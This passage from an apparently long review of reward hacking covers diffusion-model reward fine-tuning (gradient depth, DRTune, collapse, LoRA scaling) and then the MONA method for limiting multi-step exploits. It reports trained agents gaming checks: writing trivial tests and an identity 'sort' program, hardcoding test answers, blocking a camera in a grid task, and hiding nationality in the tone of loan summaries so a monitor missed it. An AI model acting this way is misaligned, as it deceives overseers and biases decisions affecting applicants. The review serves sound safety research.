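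Two further measurements suggest that the trouble at K = 50 is numerical. Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. With K = 50, a very low limit improved training substantially and a very high one impeded it, but with K = 1 the limit made almost no difference. Clark and colleagues also found that gradients for K above 30 were nearly at right angles to the K = 1 gradient, so they pushed the parameters in an almost unrelated direction.

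### Reaching the early steps without the explosion

Wu and colleagues found a way to train early denoising steps without multiplying sensitivities through the whole network. Leaving out any added noise, a denoising step has the form

x_{t−1} = a_t x_t + b_t ε(x_t),

where a_t and b_t are fixed numbers and ε is the network's estimate of the noise. The noisy picture x_t affects the next picture in two ways: through multiplication by a_t, and through the network's estimate. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies in both effects at every step. DRTune puts a stop-gradient on the network's input, so that only the multiplication by a_t remains.

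Suppose a_t is 1 and the network adds 0.1 to the sensitivity of every step. Over 49 later steps, ordinary backpropagation multiplies the first step's influence by 107, while DRTune multiplies it by 1. DRTune's gradient still includes the parameters' direct effect at the first step, but omits how a change at that step would alter the network's later estimates. It is therefore also biased, but differently from a gradient that ignores early steps.

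Each DRTune update trains a few evenly spaced steps, five out of 50 in the main experiments. Wu and colleagues gave every method two hours on four GPUs. One of their rewards combined the difference between a picture and its mirror image with a score for matching the prompt.

| Method | Steps trained in each update | HPSv2.1 (higher is better) | Symmetry error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
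| ReFL | One of the last 20 | 39.43 | 0.733 |
| DRaFT-LV | The last, with extra noise samples | 39.02 | 0.765 |
| DRaFT, K = 10 | The last ten | 37.62 | 0.725 |
| AlignProp | A random number, counted from the end | 34.04 | 0.784 |
| DRTune | Five, spread over the whole process | 40.63 | 0.055 |

ReFL (Xu et al., 2023) stops denoising at a randomly chosen late step, predicts the finished image in one step, and scores that prediction. DRaFT-LV is a version of DRaFT with K = 1 that adds fresh noise to the finished image several times and sums the resulting gradients.

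Only DRTune learned symmetry. A picture's layout forms early in denoising, which could explain why methods that train late steps failed. But AlignProp also trains early steps and failed, which suggests that training those steps isn't enough if the updates are slow or unstable. When Wu and colleagues added their stop-gradient to AlignProp, it reached a similar reward in about half as many updates. A version of DRaFT that trained all 50 steps didn't improve at all without the stop-gradient.

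These results show how well a method raises the proxy reward, not whether it reduces hacking. DRTune lets the reward influence more of the image, including any part that the reward scores wrongly. Wu and colleagues found that neural network rewards were very likely to be hacked, and they used early stopping when training Stable Diffusion XL.

### Hacking with shallow gradients

Reward hacking still occurred with K = 1, which suggests that depth is not its main cause. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, the images improved at first, but the models eventually collapsed to very similar high-reward images. Samples from K = 1 models trained on HPSv2 and PickScore lost diversity and realism. A model trained on three rewards with DRaFT-LV sometimes drew elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

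Their HPSv2 scores also distinguish overfitting to the training prompts from overfitting to the reward. All three models in this table used K = 1.

| Training reward and prompts | HPSv2 score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2, with the benchmark's own training prompts | 0.3467 | 100% |
| HPSv2, with prompts from another dataset | 0.3332 | 83% |
| PickScore | 0.2875 | 23% |

Changing the prompts reduced the gain only slightly, but changing the reward removed most of it. Part of that loss arose because PickScore and HPSv2 measure somewhat different preferences, not because of hacking. But most of what a model learned from one reward was evidently specific to that reward.

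Other methods with shallow gradient depth also overoptimized the reward. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' comparison, ReFL had done so by the 14th update, although the content of its images had hardly changed. *Diffusion-DRF* kept improving for longer than its competitors at K = 4, but still collapsed after about 3,000 updates.

Randomizing the gradient depth didn't remove the need to stop training early. On the aesthetic reward, Prabhudesai and colleagues stopped at the seventh epoch because images optimized beyond a certain score could stop matching their prompts.

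### Why maximizing a reward removes variety

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) argues that some collapse is inevitable without regularization, however good the reward model is. For a given prompt, the average reward is the average of all possible images' scores, weighted by their probability. It is highest only when all the probability is on the best-scoring image, or is spread over images that tie for the best score. Exact ties are unlikely with a learned reward.

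Suppose two images score 0.350 and 0.349. The policy with the highest average reward never produces the second, even though people might like both equally. With a KL penalty of weight 0.01, the optimal policy raises the first image's odds relative to the second by only a factor of exp(0.1), or about 1.1. The penalty preserves variety because it lowers the objective when the policy concentrates probability on a few images.

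This disagrees with Clark and colleagues, who said the collapse pointed to deficiencies in existing rewards. They tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the aesthetic predictor, but the images collapsed even at a rate of 95%. Jena and colleagues explain that a reward with dropout is just another reward, with its own best image. Clark and colleagues also rewarded differences between images in the same batch. This increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score, and giving this reward a large weight made the images overly stylized.

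Jena and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking, but it can happen even if the reward scores each image correctly. Variety is a property of a set of images, so a score for one image can't measure it.

The theorem concerns the best possible policy under the objective, and truncation doesn't change the objective. It doesn't prove that every K = 1 run will collapse, because training with a biased gradient may not reach the maximum. The evidence for collapse at K = 1 is experimental.

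### Scaling down the learned changes

Clark and colleagues compared three remedies on models trained with DRaFT-LV: early stopping, a KL penalty applied only at the last denoising step, and LoRA scaling, which shrinks the learned changes after training. They trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore to measure how well the gains carried over.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small addition BA, so the model uses W + BA. LoRA scaling replaces this with W + cBA, where c is between 0 and 1, so a developer can weaken the effect of training without training again.

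LoRA scaling worked best. One advantage over early stopping is that it doesn't depend on the flaw being slow to learn. In the earlier two-direction example, early stopping gave a squared error of 0.009 for a slowly learned flaw but 1.82 for a quickly learned one, while scaling the fully trained weights by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both cases. However, scaling can't remove the flaw as thoroughly as well-timed stopping can.

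Jena and colleagues derive a similar link to ridge regression. If the loss is quadratic around the finished weights, scaling by c = 1/(1 + α) gives the same weights as adding a penalty of strength α weighted by the loss's curvature. This penalty is larger in directions of higher curvature, so the weights shrink by the same fraction in every direction. An ordinary ridge penalty shrinks them more in directions of low curvature.

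The comparison doesn't prove that LoRA scaling is generally better. PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of the same network, so they may share flaws that this test would miss. The KL penalty also covered only one of the 50 steps. Jena and colleagues found that its best weight varied greatly between models. A weight of 10 gave high-quality images with Stable Diffusion XL but broke Stable Diffusion 1.4, which did best at 0.1. Testing each weight took 32 GPU-hours.

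Developers have used LoRA scaling alongside other limits. Clark and colleagues scaled the weights of their three-reward model by 0.75, and Wu and colleagues used 0.7 for Stable Diffusion XL, in addition to early stopping.

### Was the full-depth collapse instability or exploitation?

Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the collapse under full backpropagation to overoptimization, but the other experiments suggest that instability is the more likely cause. In Clark and colleagues' runs, the full gradient produced the lowest proxy reward of any depth, whereas a model that exploited its reward more should have scored higher. Wu and colleagues got a failing full-depth run to learn by changing only the backward pass, not the reward. Prabhudesai and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.001, five times the rate in Clark and colleagues' long runs and 50 times the rate in Wu and colleagues' main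 experiments. A high learning rate would make any instability worse.

The proxy reward at the moment of collapse would help to distinguish reward hacking from failed training. If the repeated image scores higher than the varied images it replaced, the model is hacking the reward; otherwise, training has failed.

How to interpret the collapse also depends on the reward. HPSv2 takes the prompt into account, so a single image is unlikely to score highest for every prompt, and a collapse to one image would suggest instability. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so a single image could be its maximum. Prabhudesai and colleagues don't say which reward they used when the model collapsed.

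A more decisive experiment would stabilize the full gradient with clipping and a lower learning rate, and train until the model reached the same proxy reward as a K = 1 model. If the collapse disappeared, instability would be the likely cause. If it recurred at about the same proxy reward across several random seeds, exploitation would be more likely. DRTune's stop-gradient is less suitable for this test because it changes the gradient's direction as well as its size.

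### What the last denoising steps control

Reward models for images often misjudge colour and texture. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple images and ImageReward overexposed ones, and that such models tend to give higher scores to smooth images with little detail. If late denoising steps determine these features, backpropagating through only the last few steps would mainly change the features for which the reward is least reliable.

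Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off the learned LoRA weights during different parts of denoising to test what each part controls. Early steps mainly affected the content of the picture, and late steps affected fine detail. DRTune's success with symmetry is consistent with this result.

But a K = 1 gradient also affects the earlier steps, because they share the same parameters. When Clark and colleagues applied a trained model's LoRA weights only at the end of denoising, the weights had to be active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially.

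Shen and colleagues compared early and late training without a long backward pass. Their method, Direct-Align, takes a finished picture, adds known noise, and lets the network remove a small part of it. It removes the rest exactly, using the known noise:

x̂₀ = (x_t − Δσ ε(x_t) − (σ_t − Δσ) ε_known) / α_t.

The reward model scores the recovered picture x̂₀. The gradient passes through the denoising network only once, whatever the noise level, so exploding gradients can't explain a difference between early and late steps.

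They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, on PickScore using the first 25% of noise levels, the last 25%, or all of them. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three resulting images and marked the worst one as hacked if it was too saturated, too smooth or lacking in detail. Training only on the last 25% significantly increased the hacking rate, but the rate was still considerable when training covered all levels.

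This is the most direct evidence that late steps are easier to exploit, but it has three weaknesses. Annotators were asked about flaws of colour and texture, so a model that gave every picture the same layout might have passed. They marked only the worst image, which ranks the three schedules without measuring how often each one fails. The schedules also weren't compared at equal proxy reward, so late-step training may simply have optimized PickScore further.

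### Early training alone didn't improve human ratings

In a larger evaluation, Shen and colleagues trained several methods on HPSv2.1. Five trained annotators rated the images for each of 500 prompts. The table shows the proxy score and the percentage of ratings that were "excellent".

| Model | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, no reward training | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 0.289 |
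| ReFL | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 0.298 |
| DRaFT-LV | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 0.296 |
| Direct-Align | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 0.294 |
| SRPO | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 | 0.289 |

Direct-Align trains early steps and gives less weight to late ones, yet people rated it below the original model. DRaFT-LV trains only the last step, but it beat Direct-Align on all three human measures and had a slightly higher proxy score. If shallow training were the main cause of hacking, we would expect Direct-Align to have done better on the human measures.

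SRPO's large improvement came from adding a different reward to Direct-Align. The reward model scores the same picture with two versions of the prompt, one with words for a desired quality such as realism and one with words for an unwanted quality, and SRPO trains on the difference. If the reward model gives reddish pictures an extra 0.02 regardless of the prompt, that bonus cancels out. SRPO removes some of the reward model's errors this way, instead of limiting how far training can exploit them. SRPO's ordinary HPSv2.1 score didn't rise.

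Shen and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without early-step training, the pictures became less realistic and more prone to reward hacking. Without the lower weight on late steps, they became oversaturated. Choosing the right steps may therefore help once the reward is better, but the human ratings show that it wasn't enough with the original reward.

*Diffusion-DRF* offers similar evidence from video. Its reward comes from a vision-language model that answers questions about whether a video matches its prompt, looks good and obeys physics. The evaluation scores are from VBench-2.0, a benchmark not used in training.

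| Gradient depth | VBench-2.0 score | Peak memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 52.99 | – |
| K = 1 | 53.16 | 56 GB |
| K = 2 | 54.36 | 63 GB |
| K = 3 | 55.05 | 69 GB |
| K = 4 | 55.38 | 75 GB |

Repeated runs at K = 4 had a standard deviation of 0.26, so the K = 1 model is indistinguishable from the untrained one. The last increase (0.33) is also close to the noise. The overall trend is clearer, but the model could have learned more from deeper gradients, with no difference in reward hacking. All four depths lie within the last 4 of 25 denoising steps, so the experiment provides no evidence about early steps.

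Changing the questions with K fixed at 4 had a larger effect than changing the depth. Asking only about physics gave 51.81, below the untrained model, while asking about all three subjects gave 55.38. Training with VideoAlign, a learned video reward, also sent gradients through the last few steps, and it reduced the benchmark's diversity score from 58.6 to 52.4. PickScore reduced it to 29.5, whereas *Diffusion-DRF* raised it to 64.4. Diversity can therefore fall or rise with a shallow gradient, depending on the reward.

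### Should training change the early steps or protect them?

Shen et al. and Jena et al. agree that early steps set the broad content and late steps set the detail, but they draw opposite conclusions. Shen et al. train early steps because that is less likely to spoil colour and texture. Jena et al. want to regularize early steps most strongly because those steps determine which of many possible pictures the model produces.

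Jena and colleagues' method, annealed importance guidance, needs no further training. It follows the original model early in denoising and gradually shifts to the reward-trained one. In one of their examples, a DRaFT model trained on PickScore gave an astronaut on a unicorn nearly the same pose and background every time, and the method restored variety. In their user study, it improved diversity and quality over the DRaFT model.

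Both recommendations can be right because they address different kinds of damage. Protecting early steps preserves variety in layout, but the late steps can still produce the colours and textures that the reward model overvalues. Training early steps avoids some of those flaws but gives the reward more influence over layout. Gradient depth affects which of the reward model's errors training exploits most easily, so choosing a safe depth requires knowing where those errors are.

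A third approach gives each denoising step its own training signal. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes TDPO, a reinforcement-learning method that doesn't send a gradient back through the denoising process. At each step, a second network, the critic, predicts the final reward from the noisy picture. TDPO subtracts this prediction from the actual final reward to get the training signal, and updates the model separately for each step.

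Zhang and colleagues call this a temporal reward, but TDPO still maximizes the same proxy, because subtracting a prediction that depends only on the current picture and prompt doesn't change the average update in a policy-gradient method. The subtraction usually makes individual updates less noisy.

In the TDPO experiments, Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on one reward model and scored with others. At the same training reward, TDPO scored higher on the other reward models than AlignProp or DDPO, an earlier reinforcement-learning method. Periodically resetting the critic's active neurons helped further, and it helped more than a KL penalty did.

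DDPO overoptimizes even though it doesn't backpropagate through the denoising chain, so deep gradients are not necessary for overoptimization. When Zhang and colleagues increased DDPO from 2 to 100 updates per epoch, the training reward rose faster but overoptimization got worse.

Their experiments also compare methods more fairly, using images from models with nearly the same aesthetic score, about 7. At that score, AlignProp and DDPO gave more uniform styles, backgrounds and lighting than TDPO. None of the depth comparisons described here ran a similar test of truncation, which would involve training models at several values of K to the same proxy reward, then having people judge layout and variety as well as colour and texture.

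## Does a shorter planning horizon leave less to exploit?

A shorter planning horizon can remove the incentive for exploits that take several actions to produce reward, but it can strengthen the incentive for exploits that produce reward immediately.

The usual way to shorten the planning horizon is to lower the discount factor γ. This makes delayed exploits less valuable but doesn't rule them out unless γ is 0, because rewards beyond the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), still count. At γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 actions, but an exploit that yields 10 points after 20 actions is still worth 1.2 points now, more than an intended action that yields 1 point immediately.

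### Planning with an inaccurate model

Much of the evidence for short horizons concerns agents with a wrong model of the world, not a wrong reward. Suppose an agent estimates from limited experience how likely each action is to lead to each state, then finds the best plan according to those estimates. A long plan relies on many estimates and can exploit their errors, much as a policy exploits errors in a reward model. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that such an agent can do better in the real world by planning with a lower discount factor, g, than the factor γ that defines its task.

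Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, restate the bound behind this result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from planning with g is at most

R(γ − g) / ((1 − γ)(1 − g)) + 2R/(1 − g)² · √( log(2SAN/δ) / (2n) ).

Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is how many times the agent has tried each action in each state. N is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount factor g under some model of how actions lead to states.

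The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, and it falls to zero as g rises to γ. The second is the loss from errors in the model, and it grows with g. When g = 0, N is 1 because the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so mistakes about where actions lead cannot change its choice.

The table applies the bound to a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, R = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05. It uses Arumugam and colleagues' estimate that N is about 11eᵍ − 10 for random problems of this size.

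| Planning discount g | Cost of neglecting later rewards | Cost of model errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 0.01 | 99.0 |
| 0.9 | 90.0 | 1.4 | 91.4 |
| 0.97 | 66.7 | 15.4 | 82.1 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 139 | 139 |

The totals form a U shape with its lowest point near 0.97. A shorter horizon leaves fewer policies to search, but this explains little of the shape. As the horizon lengthens, N rises only from 1 to about 20, which increases the second term by 20%. The factor 1/(1 − g)² increases that term 10,000-fold because errors accumulate over a longer plan. The bound is very loose, since no policy in this problem can lose more than 100.

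Actual performance shows the U shape more clearly. Arumugam and colleagues generated random problems of this size and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short records of experience. Intermediate discount factors did best, and the best value rose as the agent received more data. They also had the agent plan as if some of its future actions would be random, and the results were almost a mirror image of those for discounting. Shortening the horizon is evidently one of several ways to keep an agent from relying too heavily on a faulty model when it plans.

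### A lower discount factor works like a penalty

For a common family of algorithms, lowering the discount factor is exactly equivalent to adding a penalty, as Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove. Temporal-difference learning keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward from each state s. After a move from s to s′ that earns reward r, it adjusts V(s) in proportion to the error r + γV(s′) − V(s). If the real task has a higher discount factor Γ, this error can be rewritten as

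(γ/Γ) · [ (Γ/γ)r + ΓV(s′) − V(s) − ((Γ − γ)/γ)V(s) ].

The expression in brackets is the error for the real task, with the reward scaled up and an extra term that pulls V(s) towards zero. A penalty of λV(s)², with λ = (Γ − γ)/(2γ), would produce the same extra term. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 gives λ = 0.05. If every state has its own estimate and the data cover all states equally, this is an ordinary ridge penalty.

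The penalty is weak for states that rarely appear in the data and absent for states that never do. In tests on 1,000 random grid problems, Amit and colleagues found that a lower discount factor helped most when there was little data and when the data covered the states evenly. It also helped more when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid, which made a short record unrepresentative. In simulated robot-control tasks, the best discount factor varied by task and was generally lower with less data.

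### When the reward itself is wrong

These results concern estimation error. When the reward itself is wrong, a shorter horizon can make the consequences worse. Suppose flattery earns 1 point of proxy reward immediately and no true reward, while honest work earns 2 points of each after five more actions. The agent prefers honest work only if 2γ⁵ is greater than 1, so it chooses flattery when the discount factor γ is below about 0.87.

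Karwowski and colleagues, whose stopping rule uses the angle between the two rewards, also tested whether γ affects overoptimization. They generated random decision problems with 8 to 64 states, drew γ uniformly between 0 and 1, and measured how far true reward fell from its peak, on a scale from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best.

The average fall was slightly larger at higher discount factors (γ). The fitted line rises from 0.003 at γ = 0 to 0.010 at γ = 1. The correlation was 0.07 and R² was 0.01, so the discount factor explained at most about 1% of the variation. The angle between proxy and true reward correlated more strongly with the fall, at 0.29.

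Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about horizons. It discounted the true reward by the same γ the agent used, so whenever the agent gave little weight to delayed harm, the measure of true reward did too. The rewards were also random, and nothing made the exploits depend on long plans.

### How MONA separates foresight from optimization

MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is aimed at exploits that do depend on plans. Instead of counting later rewards, Farquhar and colleagues train each action to maximize only

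immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must judge the action without seeing what it eventually leads to. To train a neural network this way, developers split each recorded task into single actions and treat every action as a complete task.

If the planning horizon is too short to include the reward from a later exploit, training does not reinforce an action for setting up that exploit, even if the overseer would fail to recognize the exploit.

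Farquhar and colleagues formalize the argument with causal diagrams. An agent has an incentive to control something if a causal path leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is maximizing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths pass through every later state and reward, whereas in MONA they pass only through the action's immediate result, its reward and its approval. The agent can still gain by making its current action look better than it is, but not by setting up a reward for later.

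### Tests with language models

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks, each with two steps. The two training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second reward counted towards the first action.

In the programming task described earlier, another model checked whether the agent's tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically repeated one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, whereas the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary reinforcement learning earned more proxy reward, but MONA did better on high-quality tests kept out of training.

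Easy tests are also easier to get right, so even under MONA a weak incentive to write them could remain within the first step.

In the second task, the agent summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the artificial data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while their finances predicted it 70% of the time. The researchers wanted the agent to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalized summaries that mentioned it. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that used only finances could average at most 0.4 points per decision.

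Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that limit, while MONA came close to it. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, who were always rejected in the data, than for Welsh ones. The monitor almost never detected this. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly changed.

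The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign and rewarded references to nationality, but the agent still encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

Another language-model experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, but they ended up bidding competitively under both ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

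### A longer task in a grid

Camera Dropbox is a simple simulation that allows longer plans. On a 4-by-4 grid, the agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, although its designers want it to push in only one. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports the final figures for PPO runs from Farquhar and colleagues' released data, but did not repeat the runs in full.

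| Behaviour | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failure | 0.7% | 0.1% |

MONA could have succeeded only because the agent never discovered the exploit. To check, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA replaced this behaviour with the intended one in about as many steps as training from scratch.

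However, the overseer was unrealistically good. Its approval came from calculating the future rewards of a policy that already did the task as intended. The result shows that MONA can work when approval is accurate, but it doesn't show that real overseers can give accurate approval.

When approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but a longer horizon also made hacking more common. Even with very noisy approval, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. The range of safe horizons was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more actions. A developer who doesn't know how many actions the shortest exploit needs would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

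### What does MONA cost in capability?

MONA will usually earn less proxy reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it doesn't maximize total proxy reward. Whether it also earns less true reward depends on the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the future reward that the expert would earn by taking over after the agent's action. At every step, MONA picks the best action assuming the expert will handle the rest, and the expert's own choice is always one of the options. If the imagined expert is optimal, MONA is optimal too.

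These theorems measure success by the reward the agent receives, which may be wrong. In Camera Dropbox, the optimal policy for that reward blocks the camera. An overseer who predicted that reward perfectly would approve of blocking the camera, and MONA would learn the exploit. MONA is safe only if the overseer approves of plans because they seem good, not because they will score well.

An overseer can also fail to see why a plan is good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because an overseer wouldn't have approved it. A MONA agent could still outperform people by working faster, or by explaining a new plan well enough to win approval.

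MONA's creators advised developers in 2025 not to use it on current systems, for which they preferred better monitoring. They intend it for much more capable systems, whose exploits people may be unable to detect. Using it on those systems means giving up unexpected good plans to avoid unexpected bad ones.

Readers of a blog post by Farquhar and colleagues questioned whether MONA is useful, and one asked whether the overseer could choose the actions itself. A member of the team replied that true reward had risen during training in both language-model tasks, so the agent had improved on its starting ability. This is a better answer for the loan task than for the programming task, because the researchers had made the programming agent weaker than the model judging its tests by telling it to act like a bad programmer.

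Another reader wanted to see tasks that the researchers hadn't chosen for being easy to hack. The team had tried more realistic tasks but struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. Its core members have since moved to other projects, so it is still unknown how much capability is lost in ordinary use.

### How much can an agent do in one step?

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit within a single step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote a long series of "if" statements that returned the expected answer to each test. A penalty on long programs removed the benefit of doing this, but it worked by correcting the reward rather than by changing the horizon.

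A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. Developers can make it as small as one click or as large as a whole program. A larger step gives the agent more room for an exploit and leaves the overseer with more to check. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps that the overseer can evaluate accurately and that are too small to do unacceptable harm. These limits could become very restrictive for a highly capable agent.

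Developers can also compromise by counting the rewards of the next M actions and using approval for everything after that. Unlike a discount factor, this gives rewards beyond the limit no direct weight. But the agent can still learn an exploit longer than M actions if the first part earns reward by itself, because after learning that part it may be close enough to find the rest.

Extending the horizon doesn't always raise the reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. As a rule of thumb, though, they expect longer horizons to produce more capable agents with more potential for hacking.

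An agent could also pursue a multi-step exploit for reasons other than the training incentive. It might have acquired a goal that differs from its reward, and act now to commit itself to pursuing that goal later. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a reasonable concern but don't think it is inevitable.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

One way to automate approval is to let another model finish the task and see how well it does. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, with a frozen model making the final decision. The agent again learned to slant its summaries by nationality, and this biased the frozen model's decisions. The hack returned even though the agent still chose each action to maximize only that action's score, because the score now included the later outcome.

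This also complicates the original loan result. Early in ordinary training, the slanted summaries worked almost as well on a frozen model as on the agent, so the hack needed little coordination between steps. The agent later became better than the frozen model at using the hidden information. The final multi-step hack had developed from a nearly single-step one.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest version, the overseer approves an action only if it would help with a plan the overseer could complete. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. This allows plans the overseer can understand but couldn't carry out.

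A prediction market is riskier. Its traders might notice that a slanted summary will lead to a high reward and bid up the summary's price without the overseer learning why. At the far end of the ranking, the overseer watches the whole task and adds up the rewards, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Showing the overseer some outcomes may still be worthwhile. In the discussion under the blog post, a team member recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, to help catch simple mistakes such as clicking the wrong link. This in effect lengthens each step to include one response from the environment.

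The same discussion covered the possibility that agents would learn to impress their judges instead of completing tasks. The team member expected a weak agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful, since an overseer who mistakenly approved one click could then approve a click to go back. This works for occasional mistakes, but an overseer with a consistent bias would make the same mistake again.

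### Replacing the perfect overseer

Heath tested Camera Dropbox with approval from trained classifiers instead of a perfect calculation. One classifier estimates the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, and another the probability that it belongs to the hack. Approval is the first probability minus the second.

The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for perfect approval. Heath attributes the gap to too little training. This agent trained for 1,536 steps, or about 30 full-length episodes, while the original runs lasted about a million.

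The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can rarely push one box into the hole is unlikely to have learned to block the camera and push in two. Most settings also had only one run. Heath acknowledges that longer training could lead to either better performance or renewed hacking.

The classifiers also need labelled examples of the hack, although MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognize the hack. A more relevant test would train the approval model only on people's judgements of which actions seem useful, then run the agent for long enough to find the exploit. Heath's experiments didn't include language models, and Farquhar and colleagues' language-model tasks had only two steps, so neither set of results shows how MONA performs when a language-model agent takes dozens of actions.
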